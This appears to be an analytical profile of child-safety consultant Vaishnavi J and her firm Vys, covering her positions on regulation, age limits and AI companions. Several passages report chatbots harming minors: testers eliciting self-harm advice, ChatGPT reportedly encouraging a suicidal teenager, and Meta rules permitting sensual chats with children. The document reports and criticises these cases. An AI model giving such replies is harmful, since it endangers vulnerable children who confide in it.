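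Tests like these can prove that a protection fails, but they reveal much less about how often real children come to harm. A tester who gets a dangerous answer on the fiftieth attempt has found a real fault, but few children may ever encounter it. To estimate the prevalence of a harm, which Vaishnavi J aimed to reduce at Twitter, researchers need large surveys or the company's own records. Her proposal to combine testing with surveys is therefore stronger than red teaming alone, although companies' records would add a great deal. Vys does not seem to have published any red-teaming results.

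### The firm in 2026

Quire began as a monthly newsletter in which Vaishnavi J often wrote in the first person. By March 2026 it also carried a "Digital Childhood Briefing", a digest of new laws, company announcements and research. Farrell, a high-school intern, drafted the summer issue, and Vys consultants reviewed it and made minor edits. The issue's predictions about lawsuits and bills are not necessarily Vaishnavi J's opinions.

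The newsletter also advertises the firm. The January 2025 issue ended by offering a free first consultation, and the March 2026 briefing invited companies that needed help with Brazil's law to get in touch. Vys gains business when companies feel that new rules are urgent and difficult, so its advice is worth checking against the rules themselves.

Shortly before the summer issue, Vys held a workshop during New York Tech Week on designing products with users' ages in mind, and another with the Singapore Global Network on safety frameworks for AI applications. The firm also announced that it would take part in two sessions in July at TrustCon, a trust and safety conference. One was on designing AI for young people, and the other was on detecting child sexual abuse material with methods beyond hash matching, which finds copies of known images by comparing digital fingerprints.

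Vaishnavi J is no longer the firm's only public voice. Jen Weedon, one of its consultants, appeared on the podcast *Ctrl+Alt+Speech* to discuss Britain's and Australia's restrictions on social media for under-16s. Vys also runs workshops on parental controls, where one slide for parents reads "the best parental control is a curious connected parent". The firm's staff numbers and revenue do not appear to be public.

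Outside the firm, Vaishnavi J sits on the board of the Integrity Institute, a think tank whose members include current and former platform employees. The Integrity Institute's *About Us* lists her as a board member but not as co-chair. In 2025 Leimena listed her only as a member of advisory councils at the Integrity Institute and the Institute for Security & Technology, so she may have joined the board later. The Integrity Institute emphasises that its work is independent of technology companies' money, whereas Vys takes such companies as clients. The board also includes employees of eBay and DoorDash, so her industry ties are not unusual there.

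She advises the Sustainable Media Center and is a founding member of All Tech Is Human's Braintrust, a group of experts who help the organisation produce white papers, guides and teaching materials.

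## Her public positions on children's safety, regulation and AI companions

Since leaving Meta, Vaishnavi J has used interviews, Quire and the online magazine Tech Policy Press to argue about who should be responsible for children's safety online. In *Stuck in the Middleware with Youth*, a December 2025 episode of the podcast Ctrl-Alt-Speech, she placed herself in a "very messy middle" between people who want children off social media and people who warn against cutting them off. She does not appear to have published anything under her own name in 2026 that changes these positions, although Vys has continued to comment on new laws.

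### Why she holds companies responsible

In March 2024 the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt published *The Anxious Generation*, which blames smartphones for a decline in children's mental health. The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in *Nature* that there was no evidence that social media was driving an epidemic of mental illness. In the May 2024 newsletter from Vys, Vaishnavi J criticized both sides for giving companies no significant role.

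Her own argument starts from the fact that people at these companies designed the products, could have designed them differently and can design them better. She told Pondering AI that protections for children on social media and games had improved more in the previous five years than in the twenty before that. On Ctrl-Alt-Speech, she gave the example of private accounts, now a common default for teenagers, which protect children without anyone having to find a setting.

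She thinks that if both premises are true, the popular positions of leaving the internet alone and removing technology from children's lives both fail, because neither requires anything of designers. If children are kept off technology, companies have no young users to design for. She adds that no "magic switch" will teach children to use a chatbot when they turn eighteen.

The second premise is true but is not enough to support her argument. Meta could have made teenagers' accounts private years before it did. In Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating Instagram's Promises to Protect Teens*, the computer scientist Laura Edelson and Arturo Béjar discussed their report on Instagram's record, at a time when researchers doubted that the company had kept its earlier commitments. Vaishnavi J's argument therefore needs somebody to make companies act, and she does not rely on their goodwill. "I don't think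 we should require companies to be good people," she said at a New York event described in MediaPost's *Raising Resilient Kids In A Digital World* (2025).

She compares apps with baby food. Parents choose which jar to buy, but they can assume that none contains sawdust because somebody set a minimum standard before the jars reached the shop. In her view, parents should likewise be able to choose between apps without inspecting each one for basic safety. Doing so would hardly be practical anyway, because by her estimate a child may use seven to nine apps, each with its own parental controls, and some children have no parent with the time to manage them.

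This is an argument for regulation, yet she told Pondering AI that Vys had no public view on the Kids Online Safety and Privacy Act, which the US Senate had passed by 91 votes to 3. The bill's duty of care would have made companies check that their designs did not worsen harms such as depression and bullying. Her position is incomplete without a view on this duty, which is one of the few serious proposals for the kind of minimum standard she wants, though an adviser to both companies and governments may have good reasons to stay neutral.

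She is more definite about warning labels. In June 2024 the US surgeon general, Vivek Murthy, asked Congress to require labels on social media like those on cigarettes, as Fortune (2024) reported. Vaishnavi J objected that a label leaves the consumer to deal with the danger and gives the company no real incentive to change its features. She also said that governments restrict access to fundamentally unsafe products instead of labelling them. Governments do both with cigarettes, which complicates her argument. In his essay for *The New York Times*, *Why I'm Calling for a Warning Label on Social Media Platforms* (2024), Murthy also called for laws to restrict autoplay, infinite scroll and push notifications, and he gave such measures priority over the label. Her objection is sound against a label on its own, but he proposed the label alongside these laws.

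### The case for age limits

In the same May 2024 newsletter, she wrote that the website for *The Anxious Generation* called for action from parents, educators, young people and legislators, but not from technology companies. This may well have been true of the site that month, though nobody seems to have checked. It is misleading about Haidt's campaign as a whole, because his book has a chapter called "What Governments and Tech Companies Can Do Now" and companies would have to enforce the minimum age he wants.

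Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required ten platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, argues in *Swimming between the digital flags* that the law puts accountability "precisely where it belongs", on the platforms, and that it delays children's access instead of denying it. This is a good answer to her claim that bans relieve companies of responsibility. Her claim still holds in a narrower form, because a platform can comply by removing every fifteen-year-old and still offer a badly designed product to sixteen-year-olds.

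The best argument for an age limit is that it does not depend on companies improving their designs. In an introduction on After Babel, Haidt's online publication, he and his colleague Zach Rausch call the industry's record "terrible" and conclude that nobody can trust these companies to make AI companions safe for children. If they are right, every year spent waiting for better design exposes more children to the existing products. Vaishnavi J's testimony about Meta, where the pursuit of growth could delay safety changes for years, supports their argument.

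Her practical worry is that a ban will push young people towards apps with weaker protections, and there is some evidence for this. Vys' *The First Domino* reports that smaller services such as Lemon8 and Yope climbed the Australian download charts when the law took effect. Ben Whitelaw, the host of Ctrl-Alt-Speech, found that one newly popular app took reports of violations by email. In March 2026 Vys cited a finding by Qustodio, which sells parental control software, that a fifth of Australian teenagers under 16 were still using social media two months into the ban. Vys took this as reason to doubt the platforms' age checks, but the figure could equally represent a large reduction, depending on how many used social media before the ban.

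Other governments are acting before better evidence is available. The British government has proposed an "Australia-plus" ban for under-16s, according to the University of Sydney's *Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Restrictions and the Policy Cycle*.

### The "asymmetry" of expertise

Vaishnavi J blames many bad rules on what she calls an asymmetry of expertise. She told Navaroli that companies employ most of the people who understand how online products work, while the governments and civil society groups that are supposed to check those companies have few such people. In her view, these governments and groups therefore pick the obvious intervention and miss better ones.

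Her first example is end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. Some governments want companies to be able to search encrypted messages for child abuse. She opposes this because children have a right to privacy too. She would intervene earlier, by asking how an adult came to be in contact with a child and whether the company has already flagged someone else that adult talks to. Neither check requires reading the conversation. Both would be less effective against an abuser with a clean record, or a sports coach the child already knows.

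Someone can understand encryption well and still think that finding abused children justifies a loss of privacy, so the dispute is not simply between experts and the uninformed. Companies with many experts don't necessarily protect privacy either. Vys reported in March 2026 that Meta, citing limited use, was removing end-to-end encryption from Instagram messages.

She finds ignorance on both sides of the argument over Britain's age checks, which took effect on 25 July 2025. She told Navaroli that regulators assume companies can easily turn guidance into rules for millions of users. She thought Ofcom's wording on bullying was so broad that a cautious company would remove too much. In her view, critics treated each successful trick as proof that age checks do not work, although a person who attacks a system 500 times is not an ordinary teenager. She said the data showed that the checks were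 working more widely, but gave no figures. Some tricks are easy, though, and Vys found reports from Australia of young people asking older relatives to pass the check for them.

Her better point is that a company can use age to do more than exclude children. It might show a fourteen-year-old health information, put a warning on a violent video and hide pornography. When children lose access to material about sexuality or mental health, she blames poor policy and product design, and says regulators share the responsibility. By December 2025 she was saying that American critics of a duty of care had a real concern, and her evidence was that British users had lost access to lawful forums on these subjects. Companies had found it easier to block the forums than to work out what the law allowed.

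Checking everybody's age still puts privacy at risk, as she acknowledges in discussing American proposals for Apple and Google to check ages in their app stores. One check could serve many apps, including those of small companies, but the stores would hold data that attracts hackers. Families also share devices, and nobody has settled who is liable if a wrong age leads to harm. She wants several imperfect methods to cover one another's gaps.

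She told Navaroli that journalists covering lawsuits pay too much attention to the "bombshells" in companies' internal documents and too little to remedies. A fine that a large company barely notices could destroy a start-up, and a vague promise to follow best practice changes little. She wants courts to order specific changes, which requires lawyers who understand the product.

Less than three months later, her own testimony about Meta's 17-strike threshold became one of those bombshells. The testimony also shows why the documents matter, since no outsider could have discovered the threshold by surveying teenagers. But she was right that a remedy needs testing. In NPR's *Former Meta employee on company's settlement and the efficacy of its new* (2026), which covered a settlement by Meta that August, the former Meta researcher Jason Sattizahn discussed whether the company's new safety features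 for teenagers work.

Companies can obstruct the independent testing she recommends to remedy the asymmetry. Torney (2025), answering senators' questions on behalf of the children's media group Common Sense Media, pointed out that Meta's terms forbid users from overriding its AI safety filters, and that Character.AI's terms prohibit steps a tester must take to pose as a teenager. Vys can get permission from the clients whose products it tests, but a university or charity may need a law that protects it when it runs such tests.

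### AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot made or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service (Crowell & Moring, *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*). It is hard to separate companions from other chatbots because a teenager can confide in one built for homework. Ortutay (2025) reported on how common teenagers' use of AI companions had become in *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*.

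In FOSI's *A Conversation with Vaishnavi J on Chatbots* (September 2025), Vaishnavi J says chatbots can benefit children by explaining maths at their own pace, helping with a story, playing a historical figure or answering questions they would be embarrassed to ask an adult. She also says chatbots are cheap and always available.

She warns that children may mistake a chatbot's fluent answers for understanding, believe it cares about them and tell it things they would not want a company to keep. At the New York event she said that a child would become attached to a spoon if the spoon paid enough attention. She also warns that the same harmless question can get a safe answer one day and a harmful one the next. Her firm's testers found that ordinary childish probing could sometimes lead chatbots to give advice on dangerous self-harm techniques or encourage sexual exploitation.

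She recommends repeated reminders that a chatbot is not human, age-appropriate default settings and limits on personalisation. She also wants chatbots to refuse dangerous questions or direct users to better sources, and independent experts to test the products. But she tells parents not to ban chatbots outright and wants policymakers to focus on safeguards. She told Navaroli that a ban on all AI companions would be an example of the dramatic responses that follow a scandal and miss the underlying problem.

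Common Sense Media disagrees and advises against AI companions for anyone under 18. So does After Babel's *Don't Give Your Child Any AI Companions*, which calls them the next "uncontrolled mass experiment" on children. Public Citizen's *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026) includes a model state law to protect minors from manipulative chatbots. A contribution to Issues in Science and Technology's *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions* puts the burden of proof on the companies. It argues that society should not let untested companions shape teenagers' emotions, just as it does not let drug makers try unapproved medicines on them.

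Nearly all the benefits Vaishnavi J lists come from tutors and creative tools, which children could still use under a ban confined to companions. This strengthens these critics' case, and she does not address it. She also offers no evidence that simulated friendship does children any good, which she would need to defend companions themselves.

In *From Bans to Recalls*, Bernstein (2026) uses something like the baby-food comparison against Vaishnavi J, arguing that the proposed bans are really recalls, which take an unsafe product away from children while leaving other AI products alone. Bernstein also argues that a company that makes its companion less absorbing will lose users to rivals that do not, so the law has to set a minimum for all of them. Vaishnavi J tells clients that safety helps growth in the long run, but if Bernstein is right about competition, few companies will wait long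 enough to find out whether it does.

A case from 2025 favours her approach, though. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who killed himself after discussing suicide with ChatGPT, sued its maker, OpenAI. According to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, the chatbot gave him links to expert help but also encouraged him. A ban on purpose-built companions might not have covered ChatGPT, which is a general assistant, but better safeguards could have helped. That September, OpenAI previewed controls that let parents link their accounts to their teenagers' and described its progress on predicting users' ages. Vaishnavi J discussed these plans in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (2025). The title expresses her view that protecting young users is a condition of doing business.

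Legislators have tried both approaches. SB 243 is close to hers. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* adds that people harmed by a violation can sue. A Pennsylvania bill described by Farrell would require age assurance, parental consent and disclosure. The federal GUARD Act would bar minors from AI companions. Its sponsors narrowed it after criticism that it could cover nearly every chatbot, but EFF, a digital rights group, still opposes its age checks and says it overrides parents' choices. By August 2026 there were nearly 100 state bills on chatbots, according to ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), which also objects to age verification.

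In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, Mosseri and Wang (2025) announced that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' private chats with Meta's AI characters. By Vaishnavi J's reasoning, this control is useful but a poor substitute for making the characters safe. Character.AI went further and ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. Psychiatric Times (2026) supported both restrictions and better design, praising the company's "bold move" and recommending regular reminders that a chatbot is not human.

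### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta document of about 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and 44 state attorneys general warned AI companies that they would answer for their decisions on child safety, as Georgetown Law recounts.

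Vaishnavi J told Navaroli that such a document gives a "very incomplete picture" without the company's enforcement guidelines. She gave the example of a rule against sexual language with a young child. The company must still decide how the chatbot responds, which could range from flatly refusing to offering guidance. She stressed that she was not speaking for Meta, and she did not defend the passages.

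Her point is sound for rules that forbid something. Meta's rules forbade prostitution and solicitation on Instagram, for example, but a reader who didn't know the strike threshold would have badly misjudged them. But her example assumes a prohibition, and the notorious passage gave permission. A reviewer who applied that passage correctly would have approved a sensual reply to a child. Better enforcement would only have made such approvals more consistent, and the range of remediations would not have applied, because there was no violation to remedy.

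More context could still have shown that fewer children were affected. Meta might have had a separate filter that blocked such replies, or kept children away from those chatbots. But neither measure would explain why the company had written down that the conduct was acceptable, so the journalists had enough information to condemn the rule.

### Her commercial interest

Vaishnavi J earns her living from the kind of solution she recommends. All Tech Is Human lists safety by design, age assurance and the reduction of AI risks to young people among her firm's specialities. If companies excluded children, they would need less advice on designing for them. But bans also bring in business, because platforms have to check ages. *The First Domino* mentions the firm's age assurance work for clients alongside its account of the Australian ban. Her financial interest is therefore less in opposing bans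 than in rules complicated enough for companies to need help.

No published critic seems to have accused her of a conflict of interest. The closest criticism is in a paper she discussed on Ctrl-Alt-Speech, *The Salesforce of safety* by Lucas Wright, a doctoral student at Cornell. He interviewed companies that sell trust and safety software and found that former platform employees had founded many of them. Their experience gives them unusual credibility, which lets them shape how the industry interprets the law. For instance, some sell risk scores that no legislation requires. Whitelaw remarked that Vaishnavi J had similar influence. She praised the paper and agreed that the scores lacked consistent standards, but pointed out that Vys sells only advice. That is a real difference, but Vys also helps clients choose among those software companies, so its opinions can direct money to them.

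She says that working with both governments and companies makes her more objective. Her testimony is the best evidence that she will say things a large technology company would dislike. It may have lost her business, but it is weaker evidence of candour than voluntary criticism would be, because a witness under oath has to answer. She has been less critical of the industry in her public remarks. On Ctrl-Alt-Speech she cited private accounts for teenagers as an example of the great progress companies had made, although in her deposition she had criticised Instagram's first version of them.
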